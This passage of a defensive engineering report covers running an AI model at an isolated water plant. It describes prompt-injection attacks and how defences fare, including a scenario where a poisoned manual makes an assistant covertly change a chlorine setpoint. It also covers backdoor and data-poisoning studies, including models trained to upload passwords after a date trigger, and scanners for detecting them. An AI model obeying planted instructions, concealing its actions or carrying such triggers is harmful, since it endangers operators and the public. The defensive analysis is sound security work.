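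The model can still give wrong advice, alter records and misuse any internal tool the plant has connected to it. Altered records can cause trouble long afterwards. If hostile text makes the assistant falsely record in the shift log that someone inspected a pump, the next crew may skip the inspection, and the assistant may later treat its own entry as one written by staff.

### How defences fare against attackers who adapt

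Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks, but real attackers can change their approach when an attempt fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against users who try to make a model break its own rules. Attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero in the original reports, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

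*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection with a much more limited attacker, which had six rounds to improve each attack. The table gives both teams' results. The *AutoDojo* results are for GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model.

| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell outside material from the user's request | As low as 1% | Over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
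| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | Screens incoming text with a separate classifier | 0% | 28% | Ma and colleagues |
| DataFilter | Removes suspected instructions with a separate model | 12.6% | 33.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| DRIFT | Restricts tool calls to those the user's request implies, with a model judging conflicts | 2.6% | 6.4% | Ma and colleagues |

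Nasr and colleagues also attacked PIGuard, and succeeded 71% of the time. Their attacker could see the classifier's confidence score, while the one in *AutoDojo* learned only whether an attack had worked. The teams used different methods and models, so feedback may explain only part of the difference. Still, isolation may help by limiting feedback, since an attacker outside an air gap may never learn whether an attempt succeeded. It helps less if the plant runs an open-weight model, because the attacker can practice on a copy.

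People are still good at devising these attacks. On a selected set of cases, an automated attack succeeded in 69%, while participants in a competition organised by Nasr and colleagues together succeeded in all of them. The team concludes that a test can show that a defence is broken but can never prove that it is sound.

Newer models are better at resisting human attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Participants could see the conversation they were attacking, which real attackers usually cannot, but each attempt had to succeed within one turn.

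A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 320 attempts would be 1 − 0.995³²⁰, or about 80%. Automated attackers can easily make that many attempts. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report from November, gave a group of 16 cooperating AI agents up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The strongest attacker produced these results.

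| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted for 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted for all 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are open-weight models, the kind an isolated plant is most likely to run. The test was severe because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the Gemini models' outside defences and used harmless tool calls as the attacker's goals. A model might refuse an obviously destructive action, but changing a chlorine setpoint from 2.0 to 2.4 also looks harmless, so the test's severity should give the plant's operators little reassurance.

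A model's resistance can also fall without any change to its weights, because attackers can switch to newer models. Over 150 attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 76% of scenarios when the attacker was the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, and 34% when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon. If a plant keeps one model for three years, attackers will have newer models by then, so the resistance measured at installation will overstate the model's later resistance.

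### Limits that hold whatever the model writes

Ordinary software protects secrets better than the model does when it has something definite to check. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups meant to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while application code that checked each response before delivery let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Such code can recognise a secret that its owner has listed, but not bad advice in general. The plant therefore has to arrange the assistant's work so that simple code can check the part that matters.

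Engineers have several ways to do this, and can combine them.

- A fixed list of actions. The assistant can call only the tools on the list. If the list contains only "search the manuals" and "read the current chlorine level", no text can make it change a setting.
- Output restricted to a grammar. A grammar is a set of rules that defines every permitted output. As the model produces each token, the inference program excludes all tokens that would break the rules.
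- A plan fixed in advance. The system chooses its actions from the operator's request alone, before any model reads an untrusted document.
- Separate reading and acting. One model reads documents but has no tools, and another chooses the actions but never sees the documents.
- Tracking the origin of each value. The software labels every piece of data with its source, and refuses to use data from certain sources in certain actions.

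A small grammar can restore part of the assurance that engineers lost when they gave up on a proof. Suppose the plant lets the assistant propose a chlorine setpoint from 1.6 to 2.4 in steps of 0.1, with one of four standard reasons, or propose no change. That makes 9 × 4 + 1 = 37 possible outputs. Engineers can check how each one would affect the process, and the results hold for any model and any hostile text.

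The grammar should include a no-change option, since the model would otherwise have to propose a change every time. It should not include a free-text field for the reason, which would let hostile text reach the operator. Setpoints should be absolute values, because a series of permitted +0.1 steps could add up to an overdose.

### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, fixes the plan in advance, separates reading from acting and tracks where values come from. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in 2025, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail how it works. At the water plant, an operator might ask it to summarise a supplier's bulletin about pump P-204 and put the summary in the shift log.

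1. A planning model receives the request and a description of each tool. It writes a short program that fetches the bulletin, has it summarised and writes the summary to the log. The planning model never sees the bulletin.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the bulletin as a variable and labels it with its origin.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the bulletin and returns a summary.
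4. The interpreter gives the summary the same label, because it came from the bulletin.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the plant's policy. The policy might allow text from suppliers in the shift log but never in a command to the chlorine controller.

If the bulletin contains an instruction to change the setpoint, the reading model may try to follow it, but it can only return text. The program contains no command to the controller, and the bulletin cannot add one.

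The attacker can still falsify the summary. If the program contains a choice, such as opening a repair order when the bulletin reports a fault, false text can also determine which path the program takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. The attacker can choose only among actions that the planning model wrote down, so the damage depends on what those actions are.

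CaMeL's protection also depends on assumptions that the plant has to maintain. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that CaMeL treats the user's request as trustworthy. If an operator pastes a contractor's email into the request, the planning model directly reads any hostile text in it, so operators should attach such material as a document. The interpreter also has to be correct, and Peters-Gill and colleagues report that the present one can lose track of a value's origin when an untrusted condition determines the value.

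### What a fixed plan costs

Researchers usually measure these systems with *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases in areas such as email, banking and travel. Measurements of CaMeL's security agree much more closely than measurements of its usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%). Tallam and Miller report 67% for CaMeL's original version. SecureClaw's own design completed 59 of the tasks, and a few attacks succeeded against it.

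For comparison, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that undefended agents completed 75% of the tasks with GPT-4.1, 78% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89% with GPT-5.5. The teams used different models and set-ups, so the differences between their figures don't show exactly how many tasks are lost to a defence. Ma and colleagues compared defences on the same five models. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the models it reduced the completion of ordinary tasks more than any other defence. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, which seems too generous given these results.

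Peters-Gill and colleagues ran tests more relevant to the plant, using 112 tasks about industrial equipment, such as listing the sensors on a chiller that could reveal an overheating compressor. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points with the two strongest. A better planning model therefore reduces this drop, but an isolated plant will often have a weaker one.

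Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any data. When a search showed that the task needed an extra step, the program could not add it. In some cases a component could not find data for the right machine or dates, so it returned data for similar ones instead, and the program continued. At the water plant, that could mean restarting pump P-204 with the instructions for P-240. The program should compare the pump number in the request with the one on the page, and stop if they differ.

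Some requests, such as "Do everything in this maintenance bulletin", let the document determine the action. They give the planning model almost no information for making a plan, and they are also the most dangerous kind of request for an ordinary agent. In tests by Ma and colleagues, fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time on such requests and at most 63.9% of the time on more specific ones. Operators should name the action they want and let documents supply only the details.

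Multi-CaMeL is one of several designs that build on CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues developed it after finding that protecting each agent separately is not enough when agents delegate work to one another. One agent can include text from a document in its request to another, whose planning model then reads that text as if the operator had written it. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. The average success rate of attacks was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL, with a further loss of 3.2 points on the industrial tasks. Because the attacks did not adapt to the defence, the separate channels give more reason for confidence than the zero success rate does.

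The shift log needs the same protection. If the assistant summarizes a supplier's bulletin there, the summary should keep the label "from supplier" so that the assistant does not treat it as trusted text when reading the log a week later.

Foerster and colleagues applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the planning model has to anticipate windows it cannot see. Their version kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models and used 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. They also tested Fides, a related design that plans one step at a time while hiding untrusted content from the planning model. It reached similar success rates but used almost 30 times as many tokens, which would be hard to run on a plant's own accelerators. Neither design prevents branch steering, and both of the team's attacks got past the extra checks they added to stop it.

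### A poisoned manual at the water plant

Suppose somebody altered a supplier's manual before the plant copied it, adding to one page an instruction for any AI assistant to raise the chlorine setpoint from 2.0 to 3.8 milligrams per litre. Weeks later, an operator asks how to restart the dosing pump after a power cut, and the search returns that page.

If the plant lets the assistant use its tools freely, the assistant may change the setpoint and then answer the question correctly. The operator sees a normal restart procedure and has no reason to look further. In their competition, Dziemian and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if it included this kind of concealment, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The separate safety monitor would override the assistant's pump setting when the level reached 2.8, but it responds only to overdoses. If the page had asked for a setpoint of 0.3,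 the town would receive water with too little disinfectant until the sensor model or a hand measurement revealed the problem.

A read-only assistant cannot change the setpoint, because none of its tools can do so. It can still tell the operator to set 3.8 as part of the restart. Showing the manual page beside the answer catches many ordinary mistakes, but it may not help here because the page is false. The operator would need a copy of the manual printed before the alteration, or a limit on the control panel that blocks 3.8 no matter who enters it.

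With typed proposals, the assistant can also fill in the small form described above, and a separate program makes the change only if an operator approves it. The form does not allow 3.8. The worst values it allows are 2.4 and 1.6, and the engineers have already checked both. The screen should show the current setpoint, the proposed one, the latest reading and the document the proposal is based on. An operator who asked about restarting a pump has good reason to reject a request to change the chlorine level.

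The plant can go further by setting the plan in advance. A question about restarting a pump would then lead only to a search and an answer, and the proposal form would open only when an operator asked for help with the setpoint.

Read-only access is probably the best choice for this plant. If operators change the setpoint 30 times a month and each change takes a minute to enter by hand, typed proposals would save at most half an hour a month. That is a small benefit for giving text in documents a new way to affect the pump. Typed proposals might make sense at a plant that needs hundreds of adjustments a day, though a small dosing model with a certified bound would suit that job better than a language model.

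### Well-formed wrong answers

A grammar checks an output's form and range, but not whether the output is correct. If the water needs 2.0 and the assistant proposes 2.4 with a standard reason, the output passes every check on its form. Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in a defence that checks for signs that hostile text has changed a model's task. Their attack made the model do a different classification task from the one it was given, with more than 80% accuracy, while keeping the expected output structure.

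*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested instructions inserted into specification documents, which are similar to the plant's poisoned manual. Attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time against a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. The choice of model made the largest difference, but the type of attack also mattered. Against GPT-4o, attacks that tried to break the output's format succeeded 46% of the time, while those that falsified its content succeeded every time. A grammar would have stopped only the format attacks.

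To catch false content, the plant needs a source that the attacker did not write. For a setpoint, a program can calculate the expected dose from water flow and chlorine demand, then reject any proposal that differs from it by more than 0.2. For a restart procedure, engineers can store approved versions and let the assistant choose among them by number. It might still choose the wrong procedure, but it could not invent a step.

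### Operators who approve by habit

Approval protects the plant only if operators examine what they approve, and people who must approve many small changes soon stop checking them. They are then least prepared to notice a hostile proposal that resembles the usual ones. Al-Refai and colleagues list inadequate human oversight among the gaps they found in all four fields.

Tallam and Miller suggest asking for approval less often. In their scheme, the system carries out read-only actions after a basic check of where the data came from, asks for simple confirmation before making changes within the user's own environment when a value is untrusted, and requires stronger approval for actions that are irreversible or affect outsiders. They draw on general research into security warnings and give no measurements of plant operators, but a simple calculation supports their suggestion. If a proper check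 takes three minutes, checking 40 proposals a day would take an operator two hours, which a busy crew won't spend, while checking four would take 12 minutes.

The approval screen could require the operator to enter the current chlorine reading from a separate display before the "approve" button works. This takes a few seconds and makes the operator look at independent evidence, although people can learn to do this by habit too.

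The plant can measure how often operators approve false proposals by occasionally inserting one of its own, which the software discards even if an operator approves it. If operators reject 17 of 20, the estimated miss rate is 15%, but with so few trials the true rate could be from about 3% to 38%. Engineers should use the upper figure when deciding which actions to allow on the form.

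## Bringing models, software and updates into an isolated system

The models on an isolated network, the software that runs them, the manuals and every later update all come from outside. Because an air gap doesn't stop a tampered delivery, the plant needs a fixed procedure for checking deliveries and a policy on how often to accept them.

### The transfer procedure

To install a new language model, the plant's engineers would use a download computer with an internet connection, a quarantine computer with no connection to anything, and the isolated network.

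1. Choose the source. Engineers should download the model from the developer's own account. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, warn that other people quickly repackage open-weight models in quantised versions, and that whoever makes such a copy can add hidden behaviour. An impostor's account may have a slightly different name or files of the wrong size. If the plant needs a 4-bit version that the developer doesn't offer, it should make its own.
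2. Record a bill of materials, a list of every component with its version and origin. For a language model, this covers the weights, the tokeniser, the template that formats prompts, the inference program and its libraries. The list exposes components that nobody asked for, and shows whether a newly published flaw affects the plant. If something is missing from the list, the installation usually fails. Kubernetes' *Bootstrap an air gapped cluster with kubeadm* (2023), a guide to software that manages programs across many machines, warns that each trip across a real air gap can take from 20 minutes to several weeks.
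3. Check hashes and signatures. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file gives a different code. An attacker who replaces a file on a website can also replace the hash beside it. A digital signature is harder to forge, because making one requires the developer's private key, while anyone with the matching public key can check it. opencenter's *Air-Gap Security & Compliance* requires the public key to travel by a separate trusted route. A mismatch often means only a damaged download, but engineers should never install the file anyway.
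4. Convert the model to a format that cannot run code. An attacker can hide malware in a model file so that it runs as soon as someone loads the model, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). Files in Python's "pickle" format allow this, while "safetensors" files hold only numbers and a description of their layout. Engineers should convert files on the quarantine computer, since opening the original may start the malware. The developer's signature won't match the converted file, so they compare the numbers in both versions and sign the new one with the plant's own key. If the model will load only with extra code from the download, they should reject it.
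5. Scan everything for malware, including manuals. Scanners recognise mainly known malware, so an alert is a good reason to stop but a clean result is weak evidence of safety. Engineers can also search manuals for hidden text and for instructions addressed to an AI assistant.
6. Test the delivery on the quarantine computer, using the plant's acceptance test. Malicious or faulty software may try to contact an outside address, change files that don't belong to it or give wrong answers. It does so here without affecting the control room.
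7. Carry it across on a drive from the plant's register, or send it over a one-way link. This keeps out malware from a contractor's own memory stick. An unregistered serial number or an extra file on the drive is a reason to stop. A write-once disc prevents anyone from adding files after the test.
8. Verify the signature again inside, using a public key that is already there. This catches anyone who swapped the files on the way, as well as accidental damage.
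9. Keep the old version, together with its inference program, settings and test answers. Staff can then go back if the new version fails after a week of use. They should practise this, because old weights may not run on a new program. An attacker might also try to bring back an old version with known flaws, so the change should need two people's approval.

Google Cloud describes a tool that automates part of the second step. It examines the programs running on a group of machines, identifies common AI software, and lists what it finds in CycloneDX, a standard format. The list helps find programs that staff installed without telling anyone. It cannot replace the list made before the transfer, because the tool only finds programs that are already running.

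### Sending files over a one-way link

A one-way link usually runs over an optical fibre. The receiving computer cannot reply to confirm that a file arrived or to request a missing piece. Ordinary file-transfer programs depend on such replies and do not work over the link without special software.

Suppose the plant sends its 140 GB model at 1 gigabit a second, which takes about 19 minutes. At 1,400 bytes per packet, the file needs 100 million packets. If the link loses one packet in a million, about 100 will be missing and the hash won't match. Sending everything twice takes 38 minutes, but if losses are independent, the chance that at least one packet is lost both times is about 1 in 10,000. Error-correcting codes achieve similar reliability with less extra data.

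A one-way link controls only the direction in which data travels, so a poisoned model crosses it as easily as a clean one. The plant already sends readings to head office over an outward link. Adding an inward link would let an attacker send commands in over one link and get results out over the other. For a plant that installs a few updates a year, carrying them in on disc is safer and cheaper.

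### A signed model that the cluster refused

*AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a test system that performs many of these checks automatically. It runs on a cluster (a group of machines that Kubernetes manages together) with no network route out. Sixteen software packages, the rules for admitting them and all the signatures entered the cluster as one signed file.

Packing everything together avoids repeated trips to fetch missing components. Zarf, a packaging tool, puts everything an application needs into one compressed file. *Air-gapped Kubernetes deployments* traces Zarf's origin to US Navy submarines, whose crews had to rebuild systems at sea without outside help after a storage failure.

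In Mikhalev's system, a program checks each model before the cluster may load it. The model must come from the internal store, carry the operator's signature and have a signed bill of materials that lists an allowed licence. The program refused one correctly signed model because its bill listed GPL version 3, and the site allows only Apache 2.0 and MIT.

Mikhalev tests the checks every day and after every change with seven small workloads. One should pass, and the other six each break a rule. Those six include an unsigned model, one signed with an untrusted key and one with no bill of materials. The test also confirms that the right rule caused each refusal, because a broken checker that refused everything would otherwise get six out of seven right.

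The checks did not cover requests to the name server, which gave the supposedly sealed cluster a way out until Mikhalev closed it on 20 October 2026. The licence check also relies on the bill being filled in correctly, so a wrong entry with a valid signature would pass. The water plant could extend the method by signing a record of each model's test results and refusing any model without a signed record.

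### How few documents can poison a model

A valid signature proves that the holder of a key approved a particular file. If a model learned something harmful before the developer signed it, the signature will still be valid. The harmful behaviour may be a backdoor, which depends on a trigger word or condition that rarely occurs in testing.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how much training data an attacker would have to control. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

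The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but on none with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker who can publish a few hundred web pages might therefore be able to poison a very large model if its developer collects those pages.

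Gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless result, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect, but they did not test whether triggers survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

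Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this on models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They poisoned only the initial training data, then used clean data to train the models to operate a computer. The poisoning was meant to make a model run an attacker's command when it saw a trigger, which was either a rare string of characters or an ordinary-looking file path. The 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was the file path, and on 10.5% when it was the rare string. The attack succeeded more often on larger models, and ordinary ability tests did not reveal the poisoning.

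To get those results, Hu and colleagues replaced 100 million of 100 billion tokens (0.1%) with poison, far more than the roughly 420,000 tokens in the earlier study's 250 documents. When the share fell to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, the largest model still produced the command in some cases. A small amount of poison can therefore survive clean training, but the attack is much less reliable.

Other experiments give conflicting results on how later training affects a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences disabled a backdoor that researchers had inserted during fine-tuning. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that harmless reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can strengthen a dormant backdoor. The outcome seems to depend on how the attacker inserted the backdoor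 and which training follows. A plant that fine-tunes a model on its own clean data should check for backdoors again afterwards rather than assume the training removed them.

### How well scanners find hidden triggers

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that checks a model for poisoning using only the model's files. It uses the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them.

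1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's question, and collects 510 continuations. Poisoned models often repeat their poisoning examples, including the trigger.
2. It picks out strings that appear repeatedly.
3. It tests which strings the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and which make the output unusually predictable or different from normal.
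4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change sharply.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed reply and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the actual rate could be as high as 21%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, a fifth as many as the plant's model. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the scanner may miss triggers that vary with context, and that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

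*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that nobody can find a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. Models contain countless harmless triggers, such as a request to reply in Spanish, and a scanner cannot distinguish these from the attacker's trigger. Microsoft's results weaken this argument, because its scanner finds many triggers without being told what to look for. However, the scanner's last step scores the answers for either a fixed reply or insecure code. To find a trigger that makes the assistant name the wrong chlorine valve, the plant would need a way to score valve advice.

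Another method, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), found phrases related to a trigger, such as "you are now deployed", although none of them set off the hidden behaviour. Such phrases could help an engineer decide where to search, but they don't prove that a model is poisoned.

Pallakonda and colleagues trained models to upload a user's passwords once the system date reached 2026. The models did so on at least 99.6% of requests after that date, while their replies mentioned only the legitimate work. The team then compared four ways to detect the attack.

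| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check each tool call before it runs | The model's tool calls | Caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| Sample answers at a very high temperature | The weights and a way to recognise a malicious call | The call appeared on 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts, and never in a clean model |
| Measure how far training moved the weights | The original model and the training recipe | The largest shift was 1.5 to 2.2 times that of a clean counterpart |
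| Run standard safety and factuality tests | The tests and a clean counterpart | Did not separate poisoned models from clean ones |

The perfect detection rate is less impressive because every malicious call contained the same command. Detection is easier at the water plant than at most sites, though, because its assistant is allowed to use only two tools, so any attempt to call another is suspicious, whatever the command. If a poisoned model makes such an attempt on 2% of ordinary prompts at high temperature, running 150 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt.

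Engineers can also check for date triggers by moving the quarantine computer's clock forward a month at a time and repeating the test questions. This won't reveal a trigger based on a word or a place. If the hidden behaviour is wrong advice, engineers will have no forbidden call to detect, so restart procedures should still come from the approved set they stored separately.

### What a quarterly update misses

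After every change to the system, earlier test results may no longer apply, which is a reason to change it rarely. But the longer the plant goes without updates, the more known flaws its software contains. This conflict worsened in 2026, as AI tools found flaws much faster than before.

KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 published software flaws for the year by 13 November, compared with another tracker's count of 48,150 for all of 2025. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of published flaws. Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) gives a similar share for flaws that AI found.

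Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. Of the 1,415 flaws in Microsoft's October release, attackers had exploited one. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to CISA's list by 27 November, far fewer than the roughly 1,400 implied by VulnCheck's percentage. The number of urgent cases therefore depends heavily on whose list an operator uses.

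VulnCheck's count averages 316 new flaws a day, or about 28,500 in a 90-day quarter, of which attackers exploit about 400. Suppose 1% of them affect software that the plant runs. After a quarter without updates, the plant has about 285 new known flaws, and attackers are exploiting about four of them somewhere. With quarterly updates, the time between a flaw's publication and the next update averages 45 days and can reach 90.

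Publishing a fix can also help attackers. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers found hackers getting better at using AI to study patches and exploit the flaws those patches fix. Operators who have not installed the patch are then in more danger than before its release.

### Which flaws an attacker can reach

Isolation puts many flaws out of an outsider's direct reach, but not those in software that handles deliveries.

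| Location of the flaw | Can an outsider use it across the air gap? |
|---|---|
| A remote login page | Not while the gap holds, but a contractor's connected laptop may reopen the route |
| A program that opens documents, archives or model files | Yes, through a file that staff carry in |
| The controls on what each user may do | Only with the help of an insider or malware that is already inside |
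| The computers that scan and verify deliveries | Yes, because every delivery passes through them |

If an attacker could use one in four of the plant's exploited flaws through a delivered file, the plant would have one such flaw on average at the end of a quarter, and a 63% chance (1 − e⁻¹) of having at least one. Monthly updates would reduce the chance at the end of each cycle to 28%. Quarterly updates with a seven-day limit for these flaws would reduce it to about 7%.

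The seven-day limit also needs much less testing. In the earlier example, revalidating the language model took about 267 hours. Doing this monthly would take 3,200 hours a year, almost two people's full-time work, compared with 1,070 hours for quarterly updates.

Lists of exploited flaws cover only attacks that somebody noticed, mostly on connected systems. An attacker targeting the plant may use a flaw that is not on any list. The plant should therefore keep patching its delivery computers even when nobody has reported attacks on their software.

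### Routine, urgent and refused updates

*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) advises security teams to rank vulnerabilities by evidence of exploitation, exposure of the affected machine and business impact, as well as the official severity score. This leads to three sets of rules for the water plant.

Routine updates go through the whole transfer procedure once a quarter. Engineers install security fixes separately from new model weights, so that if answers change, they know which change to investigate. Because the system's output is repeatable, they can check a patched inference program by comparing its answers with the earlier ones. If all 400 test answers match exactly, nobody has to grade them again. The comparison takes less than three hours, at 24 seconds per question. A new driver may change the order in which numbers are added and alter some answers, and people then have to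 grade at least those.

An update is urgent if attackers are using the flaw it fixes, the bill of materials lists the affected component, and an attacker could reach that component. The plant then has seven days to install the fix. Engineers still check signatures, scan the files and try the fix on the quarantine computer, but they may limit the other tests to the most safety-critical questions and finish the rest after installation. Unlike most online services, the plant can stop all deliveries of the affected file type, or switch the assistant off and use printed manuals, until the fix is ready.

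The plant refuses an update if its signature is invalid, it needs an outside connection, it fails a safety-critical test, or the supplier won't explain what changed. Refusing an update leaves the old flaws in place, so engineers record the reason, the temporary protection and a date for reviewing the decision. They review it because later fixes may require the refused version, and the supplier may eventually stop repairing the old one. Control over later versions was also central to the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense.

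## Controlling the hardware and keeping records that can be audited

The transfer procedure gets the right files onto the isolated network. Plant staff must also be able to verify months later that the machines still run those files, and show an inspector how they verified it.

"Controlled hardware" can mean that physical access to a machine is restricted, that the machine starts with the right software, or that its components are genuine. Evidence for one is little help with the others. A server in a locked room may start with software that somebody altered before delivery, and even if the software is right, the server may contain a counterfeit chip.

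| Claim | Main measures | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Only authorised people touch the machine | Locks, custody records and tamper-evident seals | A broken seal, a wrong seal number or an unexplained entry in the record |
| The machine started with the intended software | Secure boot, measured boot and attestation | A refusal to start, or a measurement that differs from the expected one |
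| The chips do what their maker says | Known suppliers, physical inspection and tests of security features | A counterfeit part or a failed test, but often nothing |

### Custody records and seals

A custody record covers a machine from delivery to destruction. Each entry gives the date, the reason for opening the machine, the serial numbers of any parts added or removed, and the seal numbers before and after. Two people sign each entry so that one dishonest technician cannot make a change and hide it.

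A tamper-evident seal is a numbered sticker or wire that breaks when someone opens the cabinet. It can reveal an intrusion but not prevent one, and it is useful only if staff compare its number with the record and lock the spare seals away from the people who open the machines. An intrusion can go unnoticed for seven days if staff check the seals weekly, or for eight hours if they check at every eight-hour shift change.

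Many servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that can restart the machine and load software onto it. Anyone who can reach its network port can do much of what an intruder with physical access to the server could do. The plant should disconnect this port or seal it too. Old disks hold logs and passwords, so staff should destroy them on site.

### Secure boot and measured boot

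A server starts in stages. Its firmware loads a small program, which loads the operating system, which starts the inference program. With secure boot, each stage checks the signature of the next and refuses to run it if the signature is invalid. With measured boot, each stage calculates a hash of the next and adds it to a protected register before starting it. Software cannot overwrite this register, only extend it:

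new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next stage)

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The final value depends on every stage and on their order, so a change to any stage changes it.

Secure boot accepts an old program with a known flaw as long as its signature is valid. Measured boot records that the old program was loaded but doesn't stop it, so another computer has to compare the final recorded value with the expected one. The plant should use both.

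Neither normally covers the model. Engineers can add it by having the start-up program hash the weights, which takes 70 seconds for 140 GB at 2 GB a second. Boot measurements also cover only start-up, so the register does not change if an attacker takes over the inference program while it is running.

Accelerators run their own firmware. In NVIDIA's recent chips, a protected circuit called a root of trust checks this firmware before the operating system can communicate with the chip (Red Hat, 2026). The check also guards against tampering by the device's owner, so the plant cannot replace the firmware with a version its own engineers have inspected.

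### Attestation step by step

Attestation is a signed report from a chip stating which software the server started with. A separate computer can use it to check the server, which is safer than relying on a possibly compromised server to check itself.

1. The checking computer sends the server a new random number. Malware cannot replay last month's report, because that report does not contain this number.
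2. The server's hardware collects the measurements. For an NVIDIA accelerator, these cover the driver and the firmware.
3. The hardware signs the measurements and the random number with a private key that should never leave the machine.
4. The checking computer verifies the signature through a chain of certificates that ends with the chip maker's own.
5. It asks whether the maker has revoked any of these certificates, for example because somebody extracted a key.
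6. It compares the measurements with reference values for the same versions of the driver and firmware.
7. If everything matches, it lets the server join the network or gives it the key to decrypt the weights. Otherwise it raises an alarm.

According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, anyone can choose and run the checks. The makers' reference values cover only their own components, so the plant has to calculate values for its operating system, settings and weights.

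A valid report does not show where a machine is, because an identical server in somebody else's building would produce an equally valid one. The plant should therefore list the certificates of the chips it owns and reject reports from any others. Intel (2025) recommends something similar, noting that owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold.

### Attestation without the maker's online service

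The usual attestation set-up contacts the chip maker to check for revoked certificates and fetch reference values. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes three cloud services, one each for supplying reference values, verifying reports and checking for revocation. A local verifier replaces only the service that verifies reports. Intel says its attestation service still gets reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA when it uses a local verifier for NVIDIA accelerators.

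NVIDIA sells an on-site alternative called Trust Outpost, which stores both kinds of data and suits air-gapped systems. Access requires an agreement with NVIDIA, according to its *Customer-Managed Attestation*, so a buyer should settle this before ordering the accelerators.

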